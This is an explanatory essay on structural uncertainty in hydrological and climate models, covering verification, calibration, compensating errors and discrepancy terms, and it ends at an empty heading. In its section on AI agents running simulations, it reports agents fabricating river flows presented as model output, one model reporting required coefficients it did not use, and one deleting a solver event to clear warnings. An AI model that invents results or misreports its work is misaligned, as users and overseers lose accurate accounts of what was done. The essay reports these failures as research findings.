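# Structural uncertainty in process-based models: why a correct run can still give a wrong answer

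## What a process-based model contains and how its output can be wrong

A process-based model is a computer simulation that works out how a system behaves from equations for the processes inside it. Hydrologists use such models to compute river flow from rainfall, agronomists to compute crop yield from weather and soil, and climate scientists to compute future temperatures from the gases in the air. The output can be wrong because someone made a mistake in running the model, such as loading the wrong file. It can also be wrong even when the run is correct, because the equations omit a process or describe one badly. Modellers call this second kind of fault structural error, and they use the term structural uncertainty for not knowing where it lies or how much it matters.

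### A catchment as one store of water

A catchment is the land that drains to one point on a river. About the simplest model of it treats all the water in its soil and rock as a single tank:

dS/dt = P − E − kS, with outflow Q = kS

S is the water in store, P is rain, E is evaporation and Q is the flow of the river at the outlet. Hydrologists express all of these as a depth of water spread over the catchment, so that rain and river flow share a unit. (Over 100 square kilometres, one millimetre is 100,000 cubic metres.)

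Suppose the store starts with 100 mm of water, k is 0.1 per day, and 2 mm evaporates every day. On day one 32 mm of rain falls, and the next three days are dry. The model calculates outflow once a day from the water in store that morning. On day one the outflow is 0.1 × 100 = 10 mm, and the store ends the day at 100 + 32 − 2 − 10 = 120 mm. On day two the outflow is 12 mm, and the store ends at 106 mm. On days three and four the outflows are 10.6 and 9.34 mm, and the store ends day four at 82.06 mm.

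The equation for dS/dt is the balance equation, which accounts for the water entering and leaving the catchment. Q = kS is a simplified substitute for the flow through pores and cracks too numerous to compute individually, and no law of physics requires a catchment to drain in proportion to the water it holds. Modellers call such a substitute a parameterisation, or in some fields a closure, and its adjustable number k is a parameter. Rain and evaporation are the forcing, the data that drive the model from outside. The 100 mm is the starting state, and the day is the time step.

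### The same parts in a full model

Full models have the same parts but more of each. VIC, the Variable Infiltration Capacity model, is a widely used hydrological model for large areas. According to its documentation, it divides the land into grid cells much wider than a kilometre and keeps a water balance and an energy balance in each. VIC typically has three soil layers instead of the small model's one tank, and it accounts separately for forest, grassland and other covers within a cell. Water can enter a cell only from the atmosphere, so the model leaves out water that a canal brings from a neighbouring basin. Parameterisations of infiltration (which gives the model its name), flow between layers and drainage from the bottom layer replace Q = kS. VIC takes seven forcing series (precipitation, air temperature, wind speed, two kinds of radiation, air pressure and vapour pressure) and computes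 evaporation itself. It has many parameters in place of the single k. In *KISS*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents adjust six of them for one Chinese basin, including the depths of two soil layers.

The starting state grows in the same way. *Modular Assessment of Rainfall–Runoff Models Toolbox (MARRMoT) v1.2* (Knoben, Freer and colleagues, 2019) presents software that contains 46 tank-type models. To run any of them, a user must supply a starting value for every store, as well as the weather, the parameter values and a numerical method.

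A global climate model also accounts for energy in the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, according to *Understanding GCM climate change modeling and attributes, strengths, limitations*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Its forcing includes greenhouse gas concentrations. Its grid cells are far larger than a cloud, so it has to parameterise clouds. The 2021 glossary of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines parameterisation as representing processes too fine for a model's grid or time step through their average effect on the variables it does resolve. The glossary also notes that errors in the starting state of a climate prediction grow as the forecast proceeds, which limits how far ahead the prediction is useful.

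Gharari, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Information Content in the Hierarchy of Model Development Decisions*, treat the parts of a hydrological model as a hierarchy of hypotheses. The conservation law is at the top, followed by the architecture (which stores exist and what connects them), the parameterisations and the parameter values. The forcing is a further hypothesis about the world outside. Each choice takes the ones above it for granted. A value of k means something only if Q = kS is a reasonable formula, and the formula makes sense only if one store fairly represents the catchment.

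### A wrong unit, a wrong parameter and a missing dam

The table gives the outflow in millimetres per day for three runs of the one-store model and for two imaginary rivers that have something the model lacks.

| Day | Run with correct inputs | Run with rain in the wrong unit | Run with k = 0.2 | River below a dam | River when the storm falls as snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
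| 2 | 12.00 | 9.12 | 22.00 | 5.00 | 8.80 |
| 3 | 10.60 | 8.01 | 17.20 | 5.00 | 7.72 |
| 4 | 9.34 | 7.01 | 13.36 | 5.00 | 6.75 |
| Total | 41.94 | 34.14 | 72.56 | 20.00 | 33.27 |

In the run with the wrong unit, the rain file lists centimetres but the model expects millimetres, so the storm enters as 3.2 mm instead of 32 mm and the flow falls on day two when it should rise. This is an operational error, a mistake in running the model that makes the output differ from what the model implies. Multiplying the rain column by ten fixes it, and the equations need no change. Such errors are common in practice. Li and colleagues assembled guidance for running 119 Earth-science models, with 2,406 entries that each match a likely failure to its remedy, and 55% of the entries concerned unit-conversion errors or mismatched file formats.

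With the rain corrected and k set to 0.2, the modelled river flow is far too high. The error now comes from the value of k, and if the catchment really does drain like a single tank, some other value corrects it. In practice nobody knows that value exactly, which is called parameter uncertainty. A modeller can carry this uncertainty through to the output. If k could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12, the flow on day two could be anywhere from 9.8 to 14.2 mm.

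If a dam just above the gauge releases a steady 5 mm a day, no single value of k can reproduce the flow. A flow of 5 mm on day one requires k = 0.05. To keep the flow the same on day two, the store must end day one where it began, which requires 100 + 32 − 2 − 100k = 100, or k = 0.3, but that value gives a flow of 30 mm. The misfit is a structural error, meaning a mismatch between model and world that no setting of the parameters can remove. The range of 9.8 to 14.2 mm correctly reflected the uncertainty in k, but the river's 5 mm lies well outside it.

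The run with correct inputs gives no internal sign of the dam. Over the four days 32 mm of rain fell, 8 mm evaporated and, in the model, 41.94 mm flowed out. Storage should therefore change by 32 − 8 − 41.94 = −17.94 mm, and it did fall from 100 to 82.06 mm, so the water balance closes exactly. In the valley only 20 mm passed the gauge, and the other 21.94 mm sat behind the dam, for which the equation has no term. The balance had to close because the program computes each evening's storage from that day's rain, evaporation and outflow. It closes just as exactly in the run with the wrong unit and in the run with k = 0.2. A closure check can expose code that loses or creates water, but it cannot reveal that the equations leave out the water behind the dam.

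Fang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *HydroMind* that reservoirs change the pattern of runoff in many basins, and that a reservoir's purpose and degree of control affect how well models perform.

If a model has no snowpack, correcting an input error can make its output less accurate. Suppose the 32 mm falls as snow and stays on the ground. The real river recedes as in the last column of the table, and the water arrives weeks later. The run with correct inputs sends the water down the river at once. The run with the wrong unit, which lost nine tenths of the storm, comes much closer to the real flow.

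A model can include every relevant process and still have structural error if it represents one of them with a poor formula. For example, many catchments drain disproportionately fast when they are wet, but the formula Q = kS makes outflow Q proportional to storage S. If a catchment releases 10 mm a day when it stores 100 mm and 2.5 mm a day when it stores 50 mm, the wet state needs k = 0.1 per day and the dry state needs k = 0.05 per day, so no single value of k fits both.

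### Structural error and structural uncertainty

Structural error is a property of a model and the system it represents, while structural uncertainty is not knowing where that error lies or how large it is for the question asked. A modeller who has seen the dam on a map knows about the error and can judge its size, which is large for Tuesday's flow but probably small for the thirty-year total, because a reservoir can hold back only a limited amount of water. A modeller who has not seen the map has the same error in the model but does not know it is there. A model may also be adequate for its purpose even though its users cannot tell that it is.

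MOGP Emulator's *Why Model Discrepancy?*, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, holds that a difference between simulator and system always remains, however careful the builders. Among the causes it lists features too complicated to include, features nobody knew to include, and mismatches of scale. It also counts approximate solving of the equations and uncertain forcing, which makes its "discrepancy" wider than structural error in the strict sense. (Statisticians write the difference as a separate term and try to estimate it.)

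In climate science, structural uncertainty appears when models built on the same basic physics start from the same state with the same forcing and still give different results, as NCAR's *Uncertainty* explains. The spread among the results is only a rough guide to the size of this uncertainty, because the models may have been developed from the same earlier models. The spread is also not necessarily an exhaustive estimate, according to the IPCC glossary.

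### Verification, validation, calibration and defaults

Verification checks that the code solves its equations correctly. The one-store equation has an exact solution, which gives an outflow of 10.97 mm for day one if the 32 mm of rain falls evenly through the day. The calculation above gave 10.00 mm because it used the morning's storage for the whole day, which is the explicit Euler method. The implicit version uses the storage at the end of the step and gives 11.82 mm. Shorter steps bring both results closer to 10.97 mm, while longer steps can cause large errors. With a single step of thirty dry days, the explicit method removes 0.1 × 100 × 30 = 300 mm from a store that holds 100 mm. The water balance still closes, but the storage is −200 mm. Using a time step that is too long for the method is an operational error, since the equations themselves do not imply negative storage. Knoben and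 colleagues keep each model's equations separate from the routine that solves them, partly because mixing the two can change a model's behaviour.

Validation checks how well the model represents the world for its intended use by comparing its output with observations from the right place. The one-store model could match a gauge above the dam but would not match one below it. Even perfect verification cannot replace this comparison, because a program can solve the wrong equations accurately.

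Calibration means adjusting parameters until the output matches observations, as when a modeller moves k from 0.2 back to 0.1. This is the right way to fix a poor parameter value, but it can also hide a structural fault. Gharari and colleagues write that calibration usually makes such faults harder to detect.

A default is the value or formula that software uses when the user specifies none. Some defaults are numbers, but others determine the model's structure. VIC, for example, runs without its optional lake model unless the user names a file of lake data in the settings file.

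The usual score for comparing simulated with observed river flow is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(Q_obs − Q_sim)² / Σ(Q_obs − mean of Q_obs)²

The top of the fraction adds up the model's squared errors. The bottom adds up the squared errors of a forecaster who predicts the observed mean every day. A perfect run has an NSE of 1, a run no better than the mean has 0, and there is no lower limit. Take the river with snow, whose flows were 10, 8.80, 7.72 and 6.75 mm. Their mean is 8.32, and the bottom of the fraction comes to 5.88. For the run with correct inputs the squared errors add up to 25.25, so NSE = 1 − 25.25/5.88 = −3.29. For the run with rain in the wrong unit they add up to 0.25, and the NSE is 0.96. The botched run gets an excellent score, and the careful one does worse than a flat line. (For the river below the dam the flow never varies, so the bottom of the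 fraction is zero and the score does not exist.)

Real scores also vary from place to place, though over a narrower range. Li and colleagues ran VIC with the same default settings at three stations in China's Huai River basin and found an NSE of 0.661 at Xixian, 0.702 at Wangjiaba and 0.148 at Bengbu, whose catchment is the largest of the three and the most altered by people.

### When an AI agent does the running

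People who ran a model used to spend a long time preparing its inputs, which gave them a chance to notice that it contained no dams. AI agents now do this work from a sentence of instruction. Li and colleagues gave an agent one prompt with the basin and period, along with tools and written procedures. The agent then prepared the inputs, ran VIC and scored the result without human help (the next section covers how often it succeeded). *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) presents a similar workflow that sets up, runs, checks and repairs simulations in GEOS, a simulator that couples several kinds of physics. In *HydroAgent* (2026), nine leading AI models calibrated a hydrological model with up to 200 simulations for each river gauge. Fang and colleagues also let the agent choose the models to compare, the test period and the standard of success. Users of such systems can get a flow forecast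 without seeing the equation behind it, and most of the safeguards in these systems concern operational error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even when their agent runs a model correctly, it inherits the model's assumptions, parameterisations and missing processes.

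## What a successful run establishes

The usual checks on a simulation test whether the program finished, whether its output is plausible, whether it conserved water or energy, and how accurately it solved its equations. These checks catch many operational errors, and an AI agent can apply them without help. A run can pass all of them and still give the wrong flow for a river.

### Exit codes, ranges and balances

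When a program stops, it returns a number called an exit code to the operating system. By convention, zero means that no error occurred, but the program may still not have done its work. *Reliability by Architecture* describes an AI model that rewrote an entire input file for the GEOS simulator to remove some warnings. The model also deleted the event that drove the solver, so GEOS exited without taking a single time step. In tests by Li and colleagues, 67% of the failed sessions of one agent, Qwen3 Coder+, ended with exit code zero and the job unfinished.

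Unit and range checks compare each number with the values it could reasonably take. Passing them shows that no value is implausible, but a plausible value can still be wrong. In the one-store example, the wrong unit turned 32 mm of rain into 3.2 mm, which is a normal amount for a wet day. A yearly total of 90 mm would reveal the mistake in a place that usually gets 900 mm. *Reliability by Architecture* also reports a test in which the researchers put seven defects into a simulation of underground flow and rock deformation and bypassed its input checks. Five stopped the run or failed the checks on its results. The other two, a negative density for solid rock and a sealing layer with the permeability of the storage rock, passed. A range check on the inputs catches the negative density. The permeability is a normal value in the wrong place, so only a comparison with what the user asked for can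 find it.

A conservation check can detect code that creates or loses mass, but, as with the wrong rain unit, it can't detect that the wrong amount went in. One GEOS request called for injecting 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The AI-generated input files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and never stopped the injection. The runs still passed the mass balance check because the stored mass rose by exactly the amount injected.

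### Solver convergence and grid refinement

In an implicit method, the unknown storage at the end of a time step appears on both sides of the equation. For the one-store model, a line of algebra solves for it. If outflow is a nonlinear function of storage, the program usually has to guess the answer, measure the imbalance in the equation, and improve the guess until the imbalance falls below a set tolerance. The solver has then converged, which shows that it solved the equation for that step to within the tolerance, but the step may be far too long for an accurate result. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, warns against confusing this iterative convergence with grid convergence, which concerns the size of the steps and cells.

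In a test with GEOS, researchers raised the initial time step from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds and switched off a setting that damps the solver's corrections. The run completed and passed every physics check, but its results differed from the baseline by up to 8.57%, more than the 1% allowed.

Grid refinement tests the time step by repeating the run with shorter steps. The table shows this for day one of the one-store model, using the explicit Euler method and 32 mm of rain falling evenly through the day. The exact outflow is 10.967 mm.

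| Steps per day | Outflow (mm) | Error (mm) | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.000 | 0.967 | – |
| 2 | 10.500 | 0.467 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 10.738 | 0.230 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 10.853 | 0.114 | 1.01 |

The last column is the observed order of accuracy, p, which measures how fast the error shrinks:

p = ln(error with the longer step / error with the shorter step) / ln(ratio of the step lengths)

For the first two rows this is ln(0.967/0.467) / ln 2 = 1.05. Explicit Euler is a first-order method, so halving the step should halve the error and p should approach 1, as it does here. If a programmer had forgotten the evaporation term, the outflow with one step per day would still be 10.00 mm, because it depends only on the morning's storage. With shorter steps, however, the results would settle on 11.06 mm instead of 10.97 mm, and p would never settle at 1. Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification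 Procedures for Computational Simulation* recommends this order test for checking code because it is the most sensitive to coding mistakes.

Most models have no exact solution for the case a user cares about. For these cases, Roy's review emphasises Richardson extrapolation, which estimates the exact answer from runs with different steps. The runs with two and four steps differ by 0.238 mm. For a first-order method, the error left in the four-step run is about as large as that difference, so the exact answer should lie near 10.98 mm, which is very close to the true value. Roache insists on a refinement study for every new calculation, because a code that did well on one problem gives no estimate of its error on the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first quality-control measures on numerical error in fluid dynamics in 1986, according to *Procedure for Estimation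 and Reporting of Uncertainty Due to Discretization* by Celik, Ghia and colleagues.

Comparison with a known solution tests the code directly. The GEOS researchers simulated the slow settling of a loaded, water-filled soil, for which an analytical solution exists. Their largest errors were 0.334% for pressure and 1.070% for displacement. Where no such solution exists, a tester can manufacture one by choosing the answer in advance. In the one-store model, the tester might decide that storage follows 100 + 10 sin t, put that into the balance equation, and work out what rain would produce it. Given that rain, the code should return the chosen storage. The rain need not be realistic, because the test checks only the mathematics.

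Refinement and known solutions together make a strong case that a program solves its equations accurately, but those equations may still not describe the river. An accurate solution gives an outflow of 10.97 mm for the river below the dam, where the gauge shows 5 mm.

### Three thousand runs by AI agents

In the KISS study of May 2026, Li and colleagues measured how often agents complete such a run. Ten coding agents from five providers each made 100 attempts at each of three stations in the Huai River basin, 3,000 in total. Each attempt was limited to 60 minutes, twice the time an expert needs, and had 14 automatically tested milestones, from drawing the basin's boundary to scoring the simulated flow. Every agent had a knowledge package containing the tested tools, the written procedures and the list of failures and remedies.

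Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 84% of their attempts and Kimi K2.5 in 80%. Six other agents succeeded in 52% to 78%, and Qwen3 Coder+ in 33%. The weaker agents mostly failed early, while preparing the soil and weather data. Some failures had little to do with hydrology, including the timeouts that made up 88% of Sonnet's failures and the lost connections that made up 43% of Kimi's.

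The researchers then withheld the package from six of the agents and gave each ten attempts at Wangjiaba. Opus succeeded four times, the most of any agent, and Sonnet once. With only ten attempts, four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so how the agents failed is more informative than their success rates. Kimi and Qwen3 Coder+ invented river flows and presented them as model output. GPT-5.3 Codex completed runs with NSE scores of −1.0, −0.6 and −68.2. Opus and Sonnet often retried the same unresolved error until the session ended.

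The pass mark was an NSE of 0.2, which allows squared errors 80% as large as those from always predicting the mean flow. That is a low threshold, but VIC's default settings score only 0.148 at Bengbu, so a correct default run there would fail. The paper's methods section gives a looser rule that requires only a valid score. An agent that failed every Bengbu trial could not exceed 67% overall, so the 84% must include Bengbu runs that passed under the looser rule or departed from the default settings. A fit threshold is a poor test of whether an agent ran the model correctly, because the score also depends on how well the model suits the basin.

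Li and colleagues then produced packages for 117 more models. Unit and file-format errors made up 55% of the 2,406 catalogued failures and occurred in all 14 fields of Earth science that the models cover. Of the 92 packages built without human supervision, 33 were tested only by checking that the model ran on example, synthetic or analytical inputs. For most of the 25 supervised packages, the test was whether the model's output had a correlation of at least 0.5 with observations. Correlation ignores scale, so a unit error that made every output value ten times too small would not change it.

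Repeating a run shows how much its result depends on chance. In half of the 30 combinations of agent and station, the NSE did not vary over 100 runs. For the supervised packages, 37 of 75 combinations of model and site gave bit-identical output in three sessions. A colleague can reproduce such a result, and any change in it points to a change in the set-up. Repeatability does not establish accuracy, however, and 15 of the 75 combinations missed their accuracy threshold even in their best session.

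### Loud and silent errors

Some operational errors are obvious when a simulation runs, and others are not. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulation of moving atoms for which the user asks an AI agent to use a time step of 2 femtoseconds. Setting it to 1 femtosecond is a benign error, because the run wastes computer time but its physics is sound. Setting it to 10 is a loud error, because the simulation crashes. Setting it to 3 is a silent error, because the simulation finishes and returns plausible numbers even though its physics is wrong.

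Park and colleagues had a team of agents compute how fast lithium ions spread through a battery liquid. Of the team's 30 complete runs, 22 had no error, four had benign errors, and four had serious errors that gave no signal. A single agent with the same knowledge and tools passed 17 of 30 runs. Twelve of its other runs had serious errors that gave no signal, and one had a serious error that did. Across all 60 runs, 16 of the 17 serious errors gave no signal.

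A single wrong word in a command can cause a silent error. In another test, Park and colleagues had one agent write 100 scripts to measure the ions' movement. Only one was correct, even though the agent could search the software manual. The instructions required it to remove the drift of the whole liquid, but in the 99 failed scripts it chose an option that removes the average motion of the ions themselves. Every script had valid syntax, so the simulator's checker found nothing wrong. When a stronger model marked the relevant passages of the manual for the agent, the pass rate rose to 66%.

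Automatic repair can turn obvious errors into silent ones. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, Zhou, Qian and Leung had six AI models write programs to analyse the output of a climate model. Of 168 programs, nine gave the correct result, 111 crashed, 21 were visibly wrong and 27 were silently wrong. One silent failure, by GPT-5, was a polished figure of the water balance with values within 1–2% of the correct ones. The program had treated coastal grid cells as entirely land.

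The researchers then sent each crashed program back to its model with the error message, up to three times. Sixty-one programs stopped crashing, but only six of these were correct and 39 were silently wrong, which raised the total of silent failures from 27 to 66. A repair loop acts only on mistakes that raise an error message. When the models could only combine tools that experts had already tested, 137 of 168 runs were correct and eight were silently wrong. Comparing the answers of several models was a weak safeguard, because they tended to make the same mistake. In one task, five of the six averaged daily river flows into monthly values before looking for extremes.

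Stronger models have since replaced most of those in these experiments, and the rates have probably improved, but the problem persists in more capable models. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on 436 textbook calculations, and GPT-5.5 solved 97.6%. In a separate problem on smoke spreading from a source, the instructions required one published set of coefficients. GPT-5.5 used a different set but reported using the required one, so someone reading only its report would not have found the error.

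Ran and colleagues also changed single conditions in problems so that the familiar formula no longer held. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations still returned exactly the answer that formula gives. Using a formula outside the conditions where it holds is a structural error, whereas using coefficients other than those the user requested is an operational one, and neither produces an error message.

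### Mistakes by human modellers

Experts make the same kinds of mistake. Menard, Essery and colleagues (2021), in *Scientific and Human Errors in a Snow Model Intercomparison*, compared 27 snow models from 22 teams. When a result looked odd, the organisers discussed it with the team and allowed a corrected submission. Teams resubmitted results for 16 of 26 models, some more than once. The organisers dropped one model because its team could not find the source of its very large errors.

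One team had loaded the wrong weather file for a site, and the organisers noticed because the results for two sites were identical. Another had used universal time instead of local time, which made the snow look too reflective. A third model's code capped the snow at 1,000 mm of water. The paper lists twelve such mistakes and the symptom that exposed each one. In ten cases the organisers spotted the symptom, not the team that ran the model. Errors in snow mass were up to five times as large before correction as after.

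These figures aren't comparable to the agents' 84% success rate, since the teams were running their own models and had time to correct them. They do show that many operational errors get past expert supervision. In *Highlighted Paper* (2023), an interview on the European Geosciences Union's blog, Ménard observes that all modellers know this but nobody says it, and calls on them to publish the mistakes they make during development.

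The corrected runs still had the old scientific problems. The models simulated the reflectivity of snow and the exchange of heat between snow and air poorly, as they had in comparisons going back 24 years. Most of them calculate the heat exchange with a theory that assumes flat, uniform ground, and Menard and colleagues consider that theory inappropriate at every site in the study.

### Whether anyone can verify a model

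Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant show to be true, which is possible in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where every symbol means only what it is defined to mean. A model of a catchment or an aquifer is open, because it depends on things that nobody knows completely. A few soil samples stand for whole grid cells, averaging over a cell discards the detail inside it, and the measurements themselves rest on assumptions.

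Oreskes and colleagues give the example of a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home." It rains, but the person is out because of a death in the family. The statement was incomplete rather than false. In the same way, a failed prediction shows that something in a model is wrong without showing what. A successful prediction proves even less, since finding the person at home does not show that it is raining. Different models can produce the same output, and two mistakes can cancel each other unnoticed. One example is the run with rain in the wrong unit, which scored an NSE of 0.96 on a river whose storm fell as snow. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with observations can confirm a model only to a degree.

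Roache dismissed this as "worthless semantics and effete philosophizing" and kept the engineers' definition of verification, "solving the equations right". Verification in this sense is a mathematical check that needs no measurements. The refinement table above is an example.

Much of the disagreement is over the word "verification". Oreskes and colleagues accept that the mathematical components of a model may be verifiable, and Roache accepts that a verified code may solve equations with no bearing on the user's problem. They do disagree about how far mathematical verification extends. Oreskes and colleagues hold that a match with an analytical solution verifies a code only within the range of that solution, while the purpose of simulation is to go beyond it. Manufactured solutions and a refinement study for each new calculation answer most of this objection, but tests still cover only the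 cases that someone runs. Roache concedes that a limit written into the code could go undetected if no test reached it, and the 1,000 mm cap on snow was such a limit.

Roache also disagrees with Oreskes and colleagues about what comparing a model with observations can establish. Roache thinks that a modeller can validate a calculation, or a range of calculations, to a practical tolerance. Oreskes and colleagues argue that a good match with past data does not guarantee an equally good prediction, because small errors can grow over longer periods and natural systems change. For conditions close to those already tested, Roache's position is more useful, since a forecast within a known tolerance is worth having. For new conditions, the objection stands, and numerical checking cannot remove it.

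A correct run establishes a conditional statement. If the catchment drains like a single tank with k = 0.1, and 32 mm of rain falls evenly on a store of 100 mm from which 2 mm evaporates, then 10.97 mm flows out on day one. Verification can check that statement to any precision, but the model's output cannot show whether the catchment does drain that way. Li and colleagues make the same distinction for their agents, noting that a working package shows that an agent can operate a model but does not certify the model for every question.

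## How calibration hides structural error

A correct run shows what follows if the model's equations hold, and comparing its output with observations is how we test whether they do. Most modellers calibrate first and then take the good fit as evidence that the model is sound. But when the equations leave something out, the adjusted parameters can compensate for the omission, improving the fit while making the model a less accurate description of the system.

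### A dam that looks like slow soil

Suppose that the catchment above the dam in the earlier example really does drain like a single tank with k = 0.1, while the gauge below the dam shows a steady 5 mm a day. A modeller who doesn't know about the dam runs the model with that value, gets flows of 9 to 12 mm, and calibrates k against the gauge. The squared error is smallest at about k = 0.044, which gives 4.40, 5.53, 5.20 and 4.88 mm on the four days. The largest miss is 0.6 mm, so the modeller would probably be satisfied.

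The low value of k works because it keeps water in the model's soil that the real valley holds behind its dam. At the end of day four, the real soil holds 82.06 mm and the reservoir holds 21.94 mm, a total of 104.00 mm. The calibrated model has no reservoir, and its soil holds all 104.00 mm. The wrong k offsets the missing reservoir, so the river flow comes out nearly right. Modellers call these compensating errors. The same run overestimates the water in the soil by 27%.

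A common safeguard is to test the calibrated model on a period not used in the calibration. Suppose a second storm of 32 mm falls on day five. The calibrated model gives 4.58, 5.69, 5.36 and 5.03 mm for the next four days, again close to the 5 mm the dam releases each day, so it passes. If the second storm brings 64 mm instead, the model gives 7.10 mm for day six, while the dam still releases 5 mm. The calibrated parameters compensate for the structural error only while conditions resemble those of the calibration.

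### An equation with a term for structural error

Statisticians have a way of writing this problem down. It comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, who tried their method on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Siberia. In its simplest form the equation is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is an observation, such as one day's flow at the gauge. The conditions of that observation, which modellers know or can set, are x, and the parameters, whose values they don't know, are θ. The output of the simulator, the statisticians' word for a model written as a computer program, is η(x, θ). The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between the real system and the simulator, and ε is measurement error.

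The last two terms behave differently. Measurement error changes at random from one reading to the next, so it averages out over many readings. The discrepancy is the same every time the same conditions return, and no amount of averaging removes it. (Kennedy and O'Hagan also multiplied η by an unknown factor ρ. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, drop it, since one can count ρ as one more parameter.)

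Ordinary calibration leaves out the discrepancy term δ, so the parameters have to account for everything except noise. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that this forces a model with the wrong structure to fit the data and often biases the parameters.

Adding δ to the equation makes the problem explicit but doesn't solve it. The table shows the discrepancy needed for each of three values of k to match the 5 mm at the gauge exactly. All figures are in millimetres.

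| Day | δ if k = 0.05 | δ if k = 0.1 | δ if k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −5.00 | −15.00 |
| 2 | −1.25 | −7.00 | −17.00 |
| 3 | −0.84 | −5.60 | −12.20 |
| 4 | −0.45 | −4.34 | −8.36 |

Each column, added to the output of its own run, reproduces the gauge readings exactly. This works for any simulator and any θ, because if δ(x) is defined as reality minus η(x, θ), then η(x, θ) + δ(x) equals reality. Statisticians say that θ and δ are not identifiable, meaning that the data cannot determine them separately. Tuo and Wu point out that this remains true even when the real system's response and the simulator's output are both known exactly, so a longer record or a better gauge can't fix it.

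The data cannot determine which column to choose, so the choice needs another rule. The obvious rule is to prefer the smallest discrepancy, but here that gives k = 0.05, although the soil drains at 0.1.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied the effect in an example small enough to solve by hand. A machine turns effort x into work. The simulator is a straight line through the origin, η = βx, where β is the rate at which effort becomes work. The real machine loses some work to friction, and its true law is

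ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The true value of β is 0.65, the slope of this curve at zero effort, before friction matters. At an effort of 1, the machine does 0.619 units of work, compared with 0.65 on the frictionless line. At an effort of 4, it does 2.167 units, compared with 2.6.

Suppose someone measures the work at several levels of effort and fits the line by least squares, without a discrepancy term. The sum of squared errors is Σ(z − βx)². Its derivative with respect to β is −2Σx(z − βx), and setting that to zero gives

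β̂ = Σxz / Σx²

Each observation z is the true work plus noise, so substituting the true law splits the estimate into two parts:

β̂ = Σx² · [0.65 / (1 + 0.05x)] / Σx² + Σxε / Σx²

The quantity in square brackets is the machine's real efficiency at effort x, so the first part is an average of real efficiencies weighted by x². Each of them is below 0.65, so the average is too. The second part is noise with a standard deviation of σ/√Σx², where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement error. The noise shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate, but the bias remains.

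The numbers come from a lecture by O'Hagan (2015), *Inverting an Imperfect Model*. Each entry is the estimate of β, with its standard deviation in brackets, for observations spread evenly over a range of effort.

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
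| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the estimate from 11 observations is three standard deviations below the true value of 0.65. With 91 observations the estimate has barely moved, but it is between six and seven standard deviations away because the interval around the wrong value has narrowed. With unlimited data the analysis gives 0.565 with no uncertainty. The one estimate close to the true value, 0.656, is close by luck, and further data in the same range lower it to 0.605.

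The misfit is hard to see in a plot. For four noiseless measurements at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the formula gives β̂ = 16.736/30 = 0.558, and the fitted line misses the points by 0.061, 0.066, 0.022 and −0.065. The standard deviations in the table imply measurement noise of about 0.25, roughly four times the largest miss. O'Hagan remarks that even for this machine it takes a lot of data to see the curve, and that in complex models it is even harder to see what is going wrong.

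O'Hagan's other example is an object in a hot medium that is itself cooling, so the object warms up and then cools. The simulator is θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), where t is time, θ₁ is the initial heating rate and θ₂ controls the cooling. The real temperature follows 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5), which has nearly the same shape. He again fitted the simulator without a discrepancy term, to 91 observations over each of three periods.

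| Quantity | True value | Data from t = 0.1 to 1 | Data from t = 0.2 to 2 | Data from t = 0.4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating rate θ₁ | 10 | 10.57 (0.11) | 11.11 (0.13) | 12.77 (0.19) |
| Cooling θ₂ | 0.413 | 0.159 (0.049) | 0.237 (0.023) | 0.401 (0.033) |
| Time of peak | 2.24 | 5.00 (0.47) | 3.61 (0.13) | 2.52 (0.04) |
| Peak temperature | 12.17 | 19.42 (1.55) | 14.75 (0.38) | 11.85 (0.08) |

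Fitting the model to the earliest data gives the most accurate heating rate, within 6% of the truth, but the worst forecast, with a peak 60% too high. The latest data include the peak, so the fit matches its height to within 3%, but the heating rate is 28% too high. The fit that looks best therefore gives the worst heating rate, which matters to an engineer who wants that rate as a property of the object, perhaps to use in another calculation.

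O'Hagan calls parameters of this kind physical, because they have a true value that someone may want to know. Others are only for tuning, and their values don't matter so long as the output is right. The parameter k in the one-store model falls between the two, since it describes how real soil drains but no instrument measures it. Compensating errors do the most harm when people read a tuned number as a physical one, or when they use the model in conditions where the tuning no longer works.

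The narrow intervals are also misleading. In *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016), O'Hagan complains that applied mathematicians have good tools for carrying uncertain inputs through a model but make no allowance for structural uncertainty. A parameter range from a calibration without δ also leaves out structural uncertainty, because it describes how well the data determine β assuming the straight line is right.

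### What a discrepancy term repairs

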